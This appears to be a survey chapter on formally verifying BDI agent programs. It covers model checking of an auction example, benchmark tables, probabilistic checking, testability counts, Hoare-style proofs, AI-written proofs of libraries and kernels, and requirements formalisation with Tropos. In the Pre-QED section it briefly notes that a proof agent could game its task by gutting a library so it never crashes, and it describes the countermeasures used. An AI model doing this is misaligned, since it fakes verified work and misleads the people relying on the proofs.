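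Dennis and colleagues call these modalities shallow. To evaluate B(x, f), AJPF calls the interpreter's procedure for testing beliefs, which also decides whether a plan's context is satisfied. It searches the belief base and, if the language has them, applies the programmer's inference rules. In a full logic of belief, an agent typically can't believe both a statement and its negation. The AIL has a consistency test for new beliefs, but by default every belief passes it, so x can hold both "sold" and "not sold", and both lookups then succeed.

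The grammar excludes beliefs about beliefs, such as B(x, B(y, f)), because x's belief base contains facts and has no model of y's belief base. A programmer can store a fact such as y_knows_price in x's beliefs, but the checker treats it as an ordinary name with no connection to what y believes. Excluding nested beliefs lets the checker treat each modality as a simple statement that is true or false in a given state, so ordinary LTL algorithms work unchanged.

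### Checking the auction step by step

Suppose the auction program runs on an AIL interpreter, and the auctioneer sends the winner a message that makes it believe "won". The property that x eventually believes it has won is ◇B(x, won). The procedure, which Bordini, Dennis and colleagues (2008), in *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*, describe, goes as follows:

1. AJPF negates the property, which gives □¬B(x, won), and turns the result into a Büchi automaton. This is a finite machine that reads an infinite run state by state and accepts it if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Here the automaton has a single state, q, which is accepting. It stays in q as long as x does not believe it has won, and has no move once x does.
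2. Java PathFinder picks an agent and runs it for one reasoning cycle.
3. AJPF looks up whether x believes "won" and moves the automaton. If the automaton has no move left, no continuation of this run can violate the property, so AJPF abandons the branch.
4. Otherwise, Java PathFinder compares the new state, including the state of the automaton, with those it has already visited. If the run has returned to an earlier state on its own path and the automaton has stayed in accepting states, the run can repeat forever without x winning, and AJPF reports it as a counterexample. It does the same if the program ends while the automaton is in an accepting state.
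5. If the state is familiar but there is no violation, or the branch has ended, Java PathFinder backtracks to the most recent choice with an untried option. If the state is new, it continues from step 2.

In one branch, y answers x's request with a pledge before round 2 opens. Agent x then bids 250, wins and receives the message, so the automaton has no move and the branch ends. The checker backtracks and tries other orders, including one in which round 2 opens before y's pledge arrives. There, x bids only its own 100, z wins with 200, and the auction ends while the automaton is still in q. The property is therefore false, and the counterexample shows that x bid too early.

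By default, the AIL takes the first applicable plan, so this search never tries x4, in which x leaves the auction. To cover both plans, a programmer has to replace the default with a selection function that branches.

Dennis and colleagues verified a version of the auction in which this failure can't occur. The bidder with 100 waits for its partner to agree before bidding, and the auctioneer announces a winner only after hearing from everyone. The coalition then wins with 250. But all the other bidders, including the partner, bid at the start, so the partner uses the same 150 in its own bid and the joint one. The property about winning holds anyway, and only a separate property about money would reveal the double use.

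The amounts are also fixed in the code. In the simplest version, the auctioneer waits for three bids and then sends the message to whoever bid 200, without comparing the bids. The proof that the highest bidder wins therefore holds only for 100, 150 and 200, and different amounts would need a different program and a new check.

How the interpreter handles counters and idle agents affects whether this search gives useful answers. If an interpreter counted its reasoning cycles, state matching would fail because no two states would ever be equal, and the search of an agent that loops would never end. Developers therefore have to mark such counters so that Java PathFinder ignores them. Java PathFinder also doesn't assume that every agent gets a turn, so an idle agent that kept running could shut out the rest forever, and almost any "eventually" property would fail. AIL interpreters avoid this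 by putting an agent to sleep when it has nothing to do.

AJPF checks properties only at the end of each reasoning cycle, so it cannot detect anything that appears and disappears within one. Bidder x takes two cycles to replace money(100) with money(250), so AJPF can detect the state in between, when x has no belief about its money. It could not detect that state in a language that performs both steps in one cycle.

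### How long the checks take

Dennis and colleagues measured how the choice of property affects the search, using the contract net, a common scheme for sharing out tasks. In their version, a manager (ag1) asks other agents in turn whether they can achieve a goal g, and accepts the first offer. With three agents and one goal, the results were:

| Property | States |
|---|---|
| ◇(G(ag2, g) ∨ G(ag3, g)) | 79 |
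| ◇(I(ag2, g) ∨ I(ag3, g)) | 79 |
| ◇P(g) | 106 |
| ◇B(ag1, g) | 152 |
| □(G(ag2, g) → ◇A(ag2, g)) | 281 |
| □(G(ag3, respond(g, ag1)) → ◇(B(ag2, award(g)) ∨ A(ag3, a))) | 294 |

Replacing goals with intentions did not change the number of states, as expected if the modalities behave like simple statements. The temporal operators matter more. A search for "eventually" can abandon a branch as soon as the event happens, but a search for "always" cannot stop early in this way, which probably explains why the first four numbers are lower. An agent adopts the goal early in the run, g becomes true later, and the manager finds out last.

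These numbers are small, but they grow exponentially with each added agent. The experiments went up to six agents in the contract net and five in the auctions. Each state also takes a long time to compute, because a single reasoning cycle can involve a great many Java instructions. The rubbish robots make this clear, since researchers checked the same property of them by three routes:

| Route | States | Time | States per second |
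|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpeak(F) translated for Spin | 333,413 | 65 seconds | about 5,000 |
| AgentSpeak(F) translated for Java PathFinder | 236,946 | 18 hours 49 minutes | 3.5 |
| Gwendolen program in AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours | 0.7 |

AJPF visited one-fourteenth as many states as Spin but took about 500 times as long. The figures for the two translations date from 2006 or earlier and the AJPF figure from 2011, and Java PathFinder became much faster in between. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison between the two Java routes unreliable, but the gap between Java PathFinder and Spin is too large to be explained by the difference in dates. Times also depend heavily on the environment model. When the two pieces of rubbish were at fixed positions, the older Java route took only 77 seconds and Spin took 5.

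Yang and Holvoet give more recent figures in *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024). On a 2020 laptop, they verified the decisions of three mobile robots that carry workpieces through a warehouse. When each robot had one delivery to make, the model had at least 1,799 states and the check took about a minute and a half. With three deliveries each, the model had 45,743 states and the check took more than seven hours. Better tools and hardware have made it feasible to check larger systems, but have not removed the exponential growth.

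### Reducing the work

Much of the waste in checking Java programs comes from exploring thread interleavings that make no difference. While an interpreter updates its internal lists, two threads can alternate in a huge number of ways that leave the agents in the same state. Developers can mark code as an atomic section, which Java PathFinder then runs without considering other threads. Bordini, Dennis and colleagues tested this on one agent that has to pick up an object. Plain Java PathFinder visited 11,080 states in just over seven minutes, while AJPF with atomic sections visited 11 in four seconds. The gain is smaller when several agents interact, because the order of their reasoning cycles can affect the outcome and the checker still has to explore the different orders.

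Slicing removes the parts of an agent program that can't affect the property being checked, such as a plan that only prints messages. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues report that it significantly reduced the number of states for AgentSpeak programs without changing whether the properties held. As of 2013, AJPF did not include slicing.

Dennis, Fisher and Webster combined the two routes. AJPF runs the program once and numbers each state it reaches. For each state, it records only the truth values of the relevant statements, such as "the leader believes agent 1 is in position", and which states can follow. AJPF writes the resulting small graph in Promela, and Spin checks it. AJPF's own LTL algorithm already used such a graph, so exporting it adds only a small translation step between the program and the proof.

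Model checking has been tried on an agent that leads a formation of four satellites. The property was that the leader never believes something bad has happened. Successive versions added assumptions to make the property harder to check, such as that a satellite told its position eventually keeps to it.

| Assumptions | AJPF alone | AJPF builds the graph | Spin checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 min 25 s | 5 min 17 s | 2 s |
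| 2 | 7 min 9 s | 6 min 28 s | 4 s |
| 4 | 9 min 22 s | 8 min 27 s | 10 s |
| 5 | ran out of stack memory | 8 min 51 s | 22 s |

Exporting the graph to Spin saves little time for a single property, because building the graph takes almost all the time. It saves more when the graph is reused. On these figures, building one graph and running six checks in Spin would take less than ten minutes, while AJPF alone needed almost 37 minutes for the five properties it could handle. But AJPF can no longer abandon branches early, because the graph must also work for properties checked later. If a regulator has to certify the software, Spin is also one more tool to qualify.

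Verifying a small agent also keeps the search small. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) describe an inspection robot for nuclear sites whose navigation software is too complex and unpredictable to verify. They added a separate Gwendolen agent that stops the robot when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres, and verified that agent with AJPF. The proof covers the decision to stop, but not the laser scanner or the messages that carry the command to the wheels.

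### Adding probabilities

A sensor that works nine times out of ten will fail in some run, so a property that requires it to work in every run is false. Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm instead compute how likely a property is to hold. They work on graphs whose steps have probabilities. If probabilities alone determine the next step, the graph is a discrete-time Markov chain. If the agent or a scheduler also makes choices that have no probabilities, the graph is a Markov decision process, and the checker computes the lowest and highest probability that the property holds over all ways of making those choices.

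Dennis, Fisher and Webster extended AJPF to export such graphs to PRISM. They tried this on an unmanned aircraft that should evade when it detects a possible collision. The agent's program contains no probabilities, but the environment model gives the radar a reliability of 90 per cent. PRISM computed that the aircraft evades with probability 90 per cent, as expected. In a more detailed model with air traffic control and a navigation system, the figure fell to 30 per cent. The aircraft in this model could also land or change its heading on instruction, so the remaining cases were not necessarily collisions. A property about collisions would have been more informative than one about a particular manoeuvre.

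Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018), in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, instead simplified the agent language to make it easy to verify. Their Limited Instruction Set Agent (LISA) is based on Jason but treats goals as a kind of belief. In each cycle it handles all pending events and executes one step of every active plan. The interpreter therefore never chooses between events or between intentions, only between plans for the same event.

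A LISA agent is a Markov chain if no event ever has more than one applicable plan, and a Markov decision process otherwise. Izzo and colleagues state this condition as plans having different triggering conditions, but different conditions can hold at the same time. For example, the bidder's plans x3 and x4 have different contexts, but both apply whenever x has an ally.

Their example is a vessel that searches an area of sea for mines. The model has 157,072 states as a Markov chain and 270,268 as a decision process. In both cases PRISM took about 38 seconds to build the model and 2 seconds to check a property. The probability of completing the mission within 100 steps was about 0.64. This figure depends on the designers' estimates, such as a 60 per cent chance that human operators tell the vessel to continue after bad weather. Because checking a property is so quick once the model is built,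 they also propose that the agent consult the model during a mission and choose the plan with the best chance of success.

Yang and Holvoet's language vGOAL extends GOAL, and its interpreter can control robots directly. Their translator turns vGOAL programs into input for Storm and for NuSMV, a checker for the branching-time logic CTL. The translator generates the states with the interpreter's decision procedure, and Yang and Holvoet give a proof that the resulting model is equivalent to the program. For the warehouse robots, they checked that battery levels and positions are safe in every reachable state, and that some error-free run completes all deliveries. The second property is weak because it holds even if most runs never finish.

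A shortcut for the case that took more than seven hours first checks each robot alone, then checks all three together with one delivery each, for every combination of deliveries. These eleven smaller checks took 25 minutes. Any error they find is a real error in the program. If they find none, the full system may still fail, for example when one robot has started its second delivery and another is still on its first.

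### What these tools can and cannot settle

For a fixed set of agents, a finite environment model and enough computing time, the tools can settle the following types of property:

- Something never happens: the leader never believes that something bad has happened.
- Something always happens eventually: x eventually believes it has won. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives the robotic equivalent, that a robot eventually believes it has reached its destination.
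- One thing always leads to another: whenever y has the goal of bidding, it eventually places a bid.
- An agent acts only for a certain reason: y bids in round 2 only if it believes that round 2 is open.
- A property holds under an assumption: if y always answers requests, x eventually wins.
- Something remains possible: from every state, some run leads to a sale. This needs a CTL checker such as NuSMV.
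- Something has a certain probability: x wins with a probability of at least 0.9. This needs PRISM or Storm, and probabilities for the environment.

Other properties are out of reach, either because the property language has no way to express them or because the search covers only one finite system:

- Beliefs about beliefs: x believes that y believes that z has 200.
- General statements about amounts or numbers of agents: the highest bidder wins, whatever the bids and however many bidders there are. Each combination needs its own check.
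- The next step: x bids immediately after the round opens. AJPF's language leaves out LTL's "next" operator, partly because it is unclear what should count as one step of a BDI program.
- Events within a reasoning cycle, for AJPF.
- Deadlines in seconds: x answers within two seconds. The models count steps or reasoning cycles, and these have no fixed duration.
- The truth of beliefs about the real world: AJPF can compare B(x, f) with P(f), but P(f) refers only to the environment model.
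- What agents could achieve by acting differently: x and y have a joint strategy that beats z whatever z does. The checker examines the plans the agents have, and this property is about all the plans they might have had.

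## Testing and theorem proving as alternatives

Testing avoids the long searches of model checking, but an agent can have far more behaviours than anyone can test. Theorem proving can cover every amount of money and every number of rounds in one proof, and AI systems now do much of the laborious expert work it requires.

### How many behaviours a small agent has

Suppose each goal of an agent has two plans, and each plan has two subgoals that the agent pursues in sequence. The plans at the bottom contain only actions. If n(d) is the number of ways to achieve a goal with d layers of goals, and nothing ever fails, then

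n(d) = 2 · n(d−1)², with n(0) = 1

because the agent picks one of two plans and then achieves each of two subgoals in any of n(d−1) ways. The starting value is 1 because a plan without subgoals can succeed in only one way.

| Layers of goals | Goals | Plans | Ways to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 21 | 42 | 128 |
| 4 | 85 | 170 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 341 | 682 | 2,147,483,648 |

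At one test per second, testing every behaviour of the largest agent in the table would take 68 years.

Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, derived this kind of count for any number of plans and subgoals, then extended it to cover failed actions. In their model any action can fail, and the interpreter recovers as JACK does, by trying the goal's other plans until one succeeds or none is left.

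Take a goal with two plans, a and b, that consist of one action each. Without recovery, there are two ways to succeed and two ways to fail. With recovery, the agent can also succeed by trying b after a has failed, or a after b has failed, which makes four ways to succeed. It fails only if both plans fail, and they can do so in two orders. For larger trees, with one action before, between and after the subgoals of each plan, the formulas give these counts:

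| Layers | Succeed, no recovery | Fail, no recovery | Succeed, with recovery | Fail, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 26 | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| 3 | 128 | 614 | about 6.3 × 10¹² | about 1.8 × 10¹³ |

Winikoff and Cranefield expected agents to be hard to test, but they didn't expect recovery from failure to have such a large effect. Many of the runs they counted contain an implausible number of failures, but the count rises sharply even when only a few are allowed. In the tree with two layers, allowing one failed action raises the number of runs from 8 to 80, and allowing two raises it to 426.

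Recovery also makes the agent far more reliable. Suppose each goal has three plans, each plan has three subgoals, and each action fails 5 per cent of the time. With three layers, the agent fails to achieve its main goal 72 per cent of the time without recovery and 0.81 per cent with it. The second figure assumes that actions fail independently, which is optimistic for a bidder whose plans all depend on the same auctioneer, because a closed round makes every plan fail at once.

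Winikoff and Cranefield concede that their perfectly regular trees are also unrealistic. Some of their other simplifications make the counts too low. They consider only one goal at a time, which leaves out the interleaving of several intentions, and they assume that a goal never runs out of applicable plans early.

They also found that a BDI program has many more paths than an ordinary procedural program of similar size. Ordinary code can also recover from errors, and later analyses compared BDI programs with procedural programs that have exception handling.

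### Is it necessary to test every path?

Testers of ordinary software rarely try to cover every path. Winikoff and Cranefield defend trying to do so for agents because an agent's history affects what it does next. A plan that works when tried first may not work after another plan has failed and already moved the robot or spent the money.

Later work on BDI programs examined weaker standards that can require far fewer runs, such as covering every branch at least once. In the trees above, if nothing fails, 8 runs are enough to execute all 42 plans of the agent with three layers, and 32 runs are enough for the 682 plans of the agent with five. The two plans for the main goal need separate runs, but one run can try a new plan for each of several subgoals, so the number of runs only doubles with each layer.

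Such a test suite can miss the fault in bidder y. One test could have y bid, and another could have it give its money to x. Together the tests would run both plans in full, and both would pass, because the fault appears only when the plans interleave.

A tester also has to decide whether each observed run is correct, and cannot determine this from the agent's own record of success. Winikoff and Cranefield give the example of a traffic controller that achieves its goal by turning every light at a junction green. Conversely, a controller that has to route cars across a blocked bridge behaves correctly when it fails.

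### Proving a property one action at a time

A proof can avoid counting runs. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* develops a temporal logic for the agent language GOAL. The logic can refer to the agent's beliefs and goals, and its meaning comes from GOAL's operational semantics. The paper's main result is that one can prove temporal properties of an agent by proving statements about single actions.

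These statements are Hoare triples. The triple {P} a {Q} means that if P holds before action a, then Q holds after it. To prove that something is true throughout every run, it is enough to show that it is true at the start and that no action makes it false.

Consider a bidder with an amount of money m, whose open bids add up to c. We want to prove that c never exceeds m. The bidder has three actions: place(b) adds b to c, give(a) takes a from m, and receive(k) adds k to m. The triples are:

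```
{c ≤ m and b ≤ m − c}   place(b)     {c ≤ m}
{c ≤ m and a ≤ m − c}   give(a)      {c ≤ m}
{c ≤ m and k ≥ 0}       receive(k)   {c ≤ m}
```

Each follows from simple arithmetic. When a round ends, a losing bid disappears from c, while a winning bid of b reduces both c and m by b, so the condition still holds. At the start c is 0. So c ≤ m in every state of every run, whatever amounts the bidders hold and however many rivals or rounds there are, as long as no rival can change this bidder's money or bids.

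The second triple also shows that bidder y's plan for pooling money lacks a necessary condition, such as a ≤ m − c. If y has 150 and an open bid of 150, giving its money away leaves m at 0 and c at 150. The proof of the triple fails at this point, and adding the condition fixes the plan.

The length of the proof depends on how many kinds of action there are and how complex they are, not on the number of states. Theorem proving therefore avoids state explosion and can handle the general statement about all amounts that AJPF could not check.

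Finding the right condition is difficult. Suppose the requirement had been that the bidder's money never falls below zero. We can't prove this directly, because having m ≥ 0 before the bidder wins does not guarantee that it can pay. The proof needs the stronger condition c ≤ m, which is not in the requirement, so someone has to think of it. When an agent has many beliefs and goals, such conditions become long, and a small change to the program can invalidate them.

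Proving that something eventually happens requires a further argument. It is enough to show that some action produces the desired result, that no other action spoils the conditions for that action, and that the agent does not postpone it forever. This last condition depends on how the agent selects actions, so the proof needs a fairness assumption.

Alexander Birch Jensen and colleagues have formalised GOAL in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a proof). One of their examples is an agent for Blocks World for Teams, a simulation in which agents fetch coloured blocks.

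### How AI changed the price of proof

seL4, a small operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, is the standard example of how much work such proofs used to take. According to *Pre-QED*, it took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify.

Large language models suit this work because their mistakes are easy to catch. If a model invents nonsense in a proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again (Kleppmann, *Prediction*, 2025). Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream.

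Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which its Claude model wrote in a collaboration with the company Theorem. *Pre-QED* describes the method in detail. It starts from fuzzing, a form of testing that runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs. Many open-source projects already have small test programs, called fuzz harnesses, that pass such inputs to a library. The researchers turned 239 of these harnesses into theorems:

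1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V processors. It adds checks that turn invalid memory accesses into crashes.
2. A tool combines this program with formal models of the processor and of Linux processes. It then generates the statement that the program ends normally for every input smaller than 64 megabytes.
3. Claude writes a proof of the statement in the proof assistant Rocq, and Rocq checks it.
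4. If Claude finds a bug, it repairs the library. The tool generates a new statement for the repaired program, and Claude proves that one.

An agent could cheat in the fourth step by rewriting a library so that it does nothing and therefore never crashes. To discourage this, the researchers penalised repairs, gave credit for proving which inputs a repair affects, and audited all changes.

The work uncovered hundreds of bugs, including some that had gone unnoticed for years and some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. Some harnesses check for more than crashes. For example, if a harness checks that compressing and then decompressing a file restores the original, the theorem covers that property too.

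The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) are typically about 600,000 lines long and total 180 million lines. Rocq checks them, so nobody has to read them, but people still have to judge the harness and the exact theorem.

The models in this study cover only single-threaded programs on RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, a type of processor that is harder to model than RISC-V but much more common in personal computers.

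AI agents have also verified an operating-system kernel. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof about xv6, which has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The project took 102 days, including building its logical framework. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for every line of the kernel. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, including some that would crash it, and one in the formal model of the processor. The contrast with seL4's twenty person-years is large, even though the kernels and theorems differ and the 102 days measure calendar time rather than labour.

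Human work has moved from writing proofs to writing the statements to be proved. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), agents proved 22 theorems about a compression library across 1,595 sessions, while people kept control of the models and specifications. When the company Succinct used Claude to formalise a cryptography paper, it found that writing the definitions and statements that people have to trust was harder than writing the proofs (*An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*).

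Proofs still take computing time. Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, expects developers to skip a proof if it is more trouble than the mistake it would prevent. A long wait for a proof may be acceptable for a bidding agent that handles large sums, but it is less attractive for a program that is still changing, such as a prototype that its developer will rewrite the next day.

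### A valid proof about a faulty library

A fuzz harness usually makes one fixed sequence of calls, and a theorem about the harness covers only that sequence. *Pre-QED* gives an example of a library that lets a program open a piece of data, read it in portions and close it. If the data has 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 bytes twice, only 24 bytes are left after the first read, so the library should cut the second request to 24. Instead, it compares the request with the total of 64, allows all 40 and reads 16 bytes past the end of the data.

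The harness for this library opens the data, reads it once and closes it. The proof that this sequence never causes a crash is correct, but any program that reads the data twice can trigger the bug.

*Pre-QED* proposes harnesses that turn their input into any legal sequence of calls to a library. An AI agent extracts the rules for using the library from its code and documentation, and writes the rules about order in LTL, such as that a program must not read data before opening it. A proof then covers every program that follows the rules. The researchers built such harnesses for 29 libraries and published them as open challenges, because the proofs are much harder when they must cover arbitrarily long sequences of calls and the state the library keeps between calls.

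If the environment model for bidder y never delivers a request to pool money, we can prove that y never overspends, because y overspends only after receiving such a request.

### Formalising the Claude Agent SDK

In 2026 AI-written formal models were also applied to software that runs AI agents. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, about the Claude Agent SDK, the company's toolkit for building agents on its Claude models. With a couple of short prompts, Cherny had the model Opus 5.5 formalise the SDK's code in the proof language Lean, and sometimes in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems. This led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions (faults that depend on the order in which operations run).

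Some readers concluded that verification now takes only a prompt, while others objected that nobody knows what such proofs establish. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the verification company Runtime Verification, consider this objection half right. When an AI reads a program and writes a model of it in Lean, the model is an interpretation of the program. It might leave out what happens after an error, or the possibility that two functions run at the same time. A proof about the model would still pass the checker. Even if the model is accurate, the specification can be wrong.

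In one test, researchers asked Claude to model Etcd, a data store that keeps its copies consistent with an algorithm called Raft. Claude returned essentially the textbook description of Raft, which passed every check but bore little relation to Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100 per cent for correct syntax but only about 46 per cent for agreement with the code.

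This weakness matters less for finding bugs than for showing that there are none. If a model of the SDK contains a race condition, a developer can look for it in the real code and fix it if it is there, however inaccurate the rest of the model may be. A false alarm wastes some of the developer's time. But we can learn something about the SDK from a fault-free model only if the model matches the code.

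Formalising has exposed real faults in other projects too. Succinct found that one of its protocols had a slightly weaker privacy guarantee than its paper claimed, an error within 30 pages of dense mathematics. Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that work on proofs for parts of the Monad blockchain revealed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed.

Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code into a formal model by fixed rules, ideally with a verified translator. A mistake in a rule then has to be fixed only once. An easier check is to run the model and the program on the same random inputs and compare the results. This can reveal differences between them but can't prove that there are none.

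Testing can also check parts of a system that a proof assumes are correct. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified checker that runs inside an operating-system kernel. Its developers fuzzed the checker with about 64 million altered inputs to test whether the compiled code behaves as their formal description of C predicts, and they found no crashes or memory errors. In *log who watches the watchers*, a programmer fuzzed a verified version of the compression library zlib and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs and the proof did not cover.

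### The agent's software and its decisions

Keles (2026) observes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified." A proof about an agent may concern the software around it, such as the interpreter or the SDK, or the decisions the agent makes.

Even if we prove that the interpreter running the auction never crashes or loses a message, bidder y can still bid money it has given away, because the interpreter executes y's plans as written. The proof that c ≤ m rules out this mistake, but it assumes that the interpreter checks each action's condition before performing the action. A guarantee about the running bidder therefore needs both proofs, and the verified interpreter must follow the rules assumed in the proof that c ≤ m.

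The xv6 project connected a kernel to the programs running on it in this way. One of its theorems is about a small program, echo, running on the verified kernel, so anyone who trusts the theorem doesn't have to trust xv6's code separately. Doing the same for a BDI agent would mean proving that the interpreter follows its operational semantics, then using that semantics to prove properties of the agent's plans.

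In agents built with the Claude Agent SDK, the decisions come from a neural network, and proofs about networks need different methods. A proof about the surrounding software can still be useful if it treats the network's output as arbitrary input. It might show, for example, that the software never executes a payment above a fixed limit, whatever the network outputs. The agent could still spend the permitted amount on the wrong thing.

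## From requirements to formal specifications

A specification starts as something a person wants, such as "the highest offer wins, and no bidder pays without winning". Before a model checker can use this sentence, someone has to decide what counts as an offer, a win or a payment in the program, and when the statement has to hold. Now that AI has made proofs easier to produce, this step takes up a larger share of the work. Agent researchers have developed design methods that lead from requirements to a program in fixed stages. More recently, researchers have used language models to translate requirements directly into logic.

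### What the methodologies produce

The methodology Gaia treats a multi-agent system as an organisation made up of roles. Wooldridge, Jennings and Kinny, in *A Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design* (1999), describe a role by its protocols (how it interacts with other roles), its permissions (what information it may read, change or generate) and its responsibilities. They divide responsibilities into liveness and safety. A bidder's role might look like this:

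```
Permissions   reads    budget, result
              changes  spent
Liveness      Bidder = (AwaitRound . Bid . AwaitResult)+ . [Pay]
Safety        spent ≤ budget
```

The dot means "followed by", the plus sign means "one or more times", and square brackets mark an optional step. The safety line translates directly into the LTL formula G(spent ≤ budget). The liveness line describes a set of permitted runs, so a tool could turn it into a Büchi automaton like those AJPF uses. But the liveness line gives only the order of the steps, not the conditions for taking them, so it allows a bidder to pay after losing. The designer has to rule this out under safety.

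Wooldridge and colleagues intended Gaia for cooperative systems, in which all agents serve some overall measure of quality. They exclude systems with true conflict, such as one in which three bidders want the same item. Gaia can describe the bidders' roles, but it doesn't help with working out how they might act against each other.

In *Tropos* (2004), Bresciani, Perini and colleagues start with the people and organisations that want the system, which they call actors, and record what each one wants. A goal has a clear criterion for success, whereas a softgoal, such as "taxes well spent", does not. Designers split a goal into subgoals that are all necessary, or into alternatives of which one is enough. They also record dependencies, where one actor relies on another to achieve a goal, carry out a plan or deliver a resource. The first actor is vulnerable if the second fails to deliver, so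 the dependencies also show which assumptions about other agents a proof will need. Designers add the software to this model as another actor, and in later phases they divide it into agents and then write the code.

Prometheus is closer to the BDI languages. In Padgham and Winikoff's *Prometheus* (2002), designers first list what the system perceives and does, and write scenarios. They then decide which agents should exist and what messages those agents exchange, and finally design each agent's plans, events and data. A scenario shows one sequence of steps, such as a customer buying a book, whereas a protocol defines every permitted sequence of messages. Khallouf and Winikoff, in *The goal-oriented design of agent systems* (2009), argued that methodologies used goals in requirements and in programs but lacked a goal-oriented design process in between, and refined Prometheus to add one.

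O-MaSE extends an older methodology, MaSE, with models of an organisation's goals, roles and capabilities. It also lets developers assemble their own process from standard parts. MaSE treated agents as black boxes and did not cover the design of their plans. In O-MaSE, developers can draw plans as finite state machines, which are close to what a model checker takes as input.

### What a machine can check in a design

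In *Tool Support for Agent Development using the Prometheus Methodology*, Padgham, Thangarajah and Winikoff describe a design editor that prevents some errors as the designer works. For example, a design cannot refer to an agent that does not exist, and a plan cannot write to data that its agent may only read. On request, the editor also reports data that a plan writes but no plan reads, and messages that do not match the agreed protocol.

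These checks compare documents with each other without exploring runs. In the auction, they could detect that bidder y sends a pledge for which x has no plan, but not that y bids money it has already given away, because each of y's plans is consistent with the design.

Other products must be translated before a machine can examine their behaviour. *Validating MAS Analysis Models with the ASEME Methodology* presents a tool that converts Gaia's liveness expressions into process models, which designers can simulate and show to business partners. Simulation covers only the runs that someone tries. A softgoal such as "a fair auction" cannot be checked until someone replaces it with a definite criterion.

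### The auction from goals to formulas

In the style of Tropos, the auction requirement might become this goal model:

```
Auctioneer   goal: item sold to the highest offer (all of these)
                 offers collected
                 highest offer identified
                 item awarded to the bidder who made it
                 payment received  <- depends on the winning bidder
Bidder       goal: item obtained   <- depends on the auctioneer
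```

Writing this down raises questions that the original sentence leaves open. Who wins if two offers are equally high? Does "highest" refer to round 2 alone or to both rounds? If y gives its 150 to x and x wins, has y paid without winning? Suppose the seller answers that ties cannot occur, that only round 2 counts, and that only money sent to the auctioneer is a payment.

For each bidder i, let highest_i become true when round 2 closes if i has made the highest offer. Let won_i become true when the auctioneer awards the item to i. Both then stay true. Let pay_i be true in any state in which i pays the auctioneer. The requirement then becomes three formulas for each bidder:

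```
(1)  G(won_i → highest_i)       only the highest offer wins
(2)  G(highest_i → F won_i)     the highest offer does eventually win
(3)  G(pay_i → won_i)           a bidder pays only once it has won
```

Formalizing "the highest offer wins" requires both (1) and (2), because an auctioneer that never awards the item satisfies (1), and one that awards it to everybody satisfies (2).

### Vacuous truth

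Now suppose the designer wants to make clear that formula (2) is about round 2, and adds a condition that the round is open:

```
G((open ∧ highest_i) → F won_i)
```

This formula's condition requires "open" and "highest_i" to be true together, which never happens because highest_i becomes true only when the round closes. An implication with a false condition counts as true, so the formula holds in every run, even if the auctioneer always gives the item to the lowest bidder. Logicians call this vacuous truth. The shopping agent that never left home passed its check in the same way.

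The same thing can happen in mathematics. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which a model had to translate the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false claim became provable.

A simple vacuity check is to replace the conclusion with "false" and run the checker again. For the faulty auction formula, this means checking G¬(open ∧ highest_i). If this holds, the condition never occurs. Otherwise, the checker returns a run in which it does, and the designer can inspect that run.

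A vacuous result is not always a mistake. If x has 100 and the bidders cannot pool their money, x never makes the highest offer, so formula (2) holds vacuously for x. The designer has to decide whether the condition should be possible.

### Formal Tropos

Formal Tropos connects a goal model to a model checker most directly. Fuxman, Liu and colleagues, in *Specifying and Analyzing Early Requirements in Tropos*, add conditions to each goal and dependency, stating when it can arise and when it counts as fulfilled. Here is such a condition for payment in the auction:

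```
Resource Dependency Payment
    Mode achieve
    Depender Auctioneer
    Dependee Bidder
    Creation condition
        ∃ w : Award (w.depender = dependee ∧ Fulfilled(w))
```

The auctioneer can start to expect a payment from a bidder only if that bidder has already received the award. Designers can derive many conditions from the diagram by fixed rules. For example, a subgoal arises only while its parent goal is unfulfilled, and a goal split into necessary parts requires all of them. They then correct these conditions and add others by hand.

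A program called the T-Tool translates the result into temporal logic and passes it to the model checker NuSMV. If C is the conjunction of all the conditions, the T-Tool can answer three types of question:

- Consistency: does any run satisfy C? If not, the requirements contradict each other, and every property follows vacuously.
- Possibility: does some run satisfy both C and a desired outcome, such as a student passing a course after failing an exam? If not, the requirements are too strict.
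- Assertion: does every run that satisfies C also satisfy a given property? If not, the requirements are too loose, and the tool returns a counterexample.

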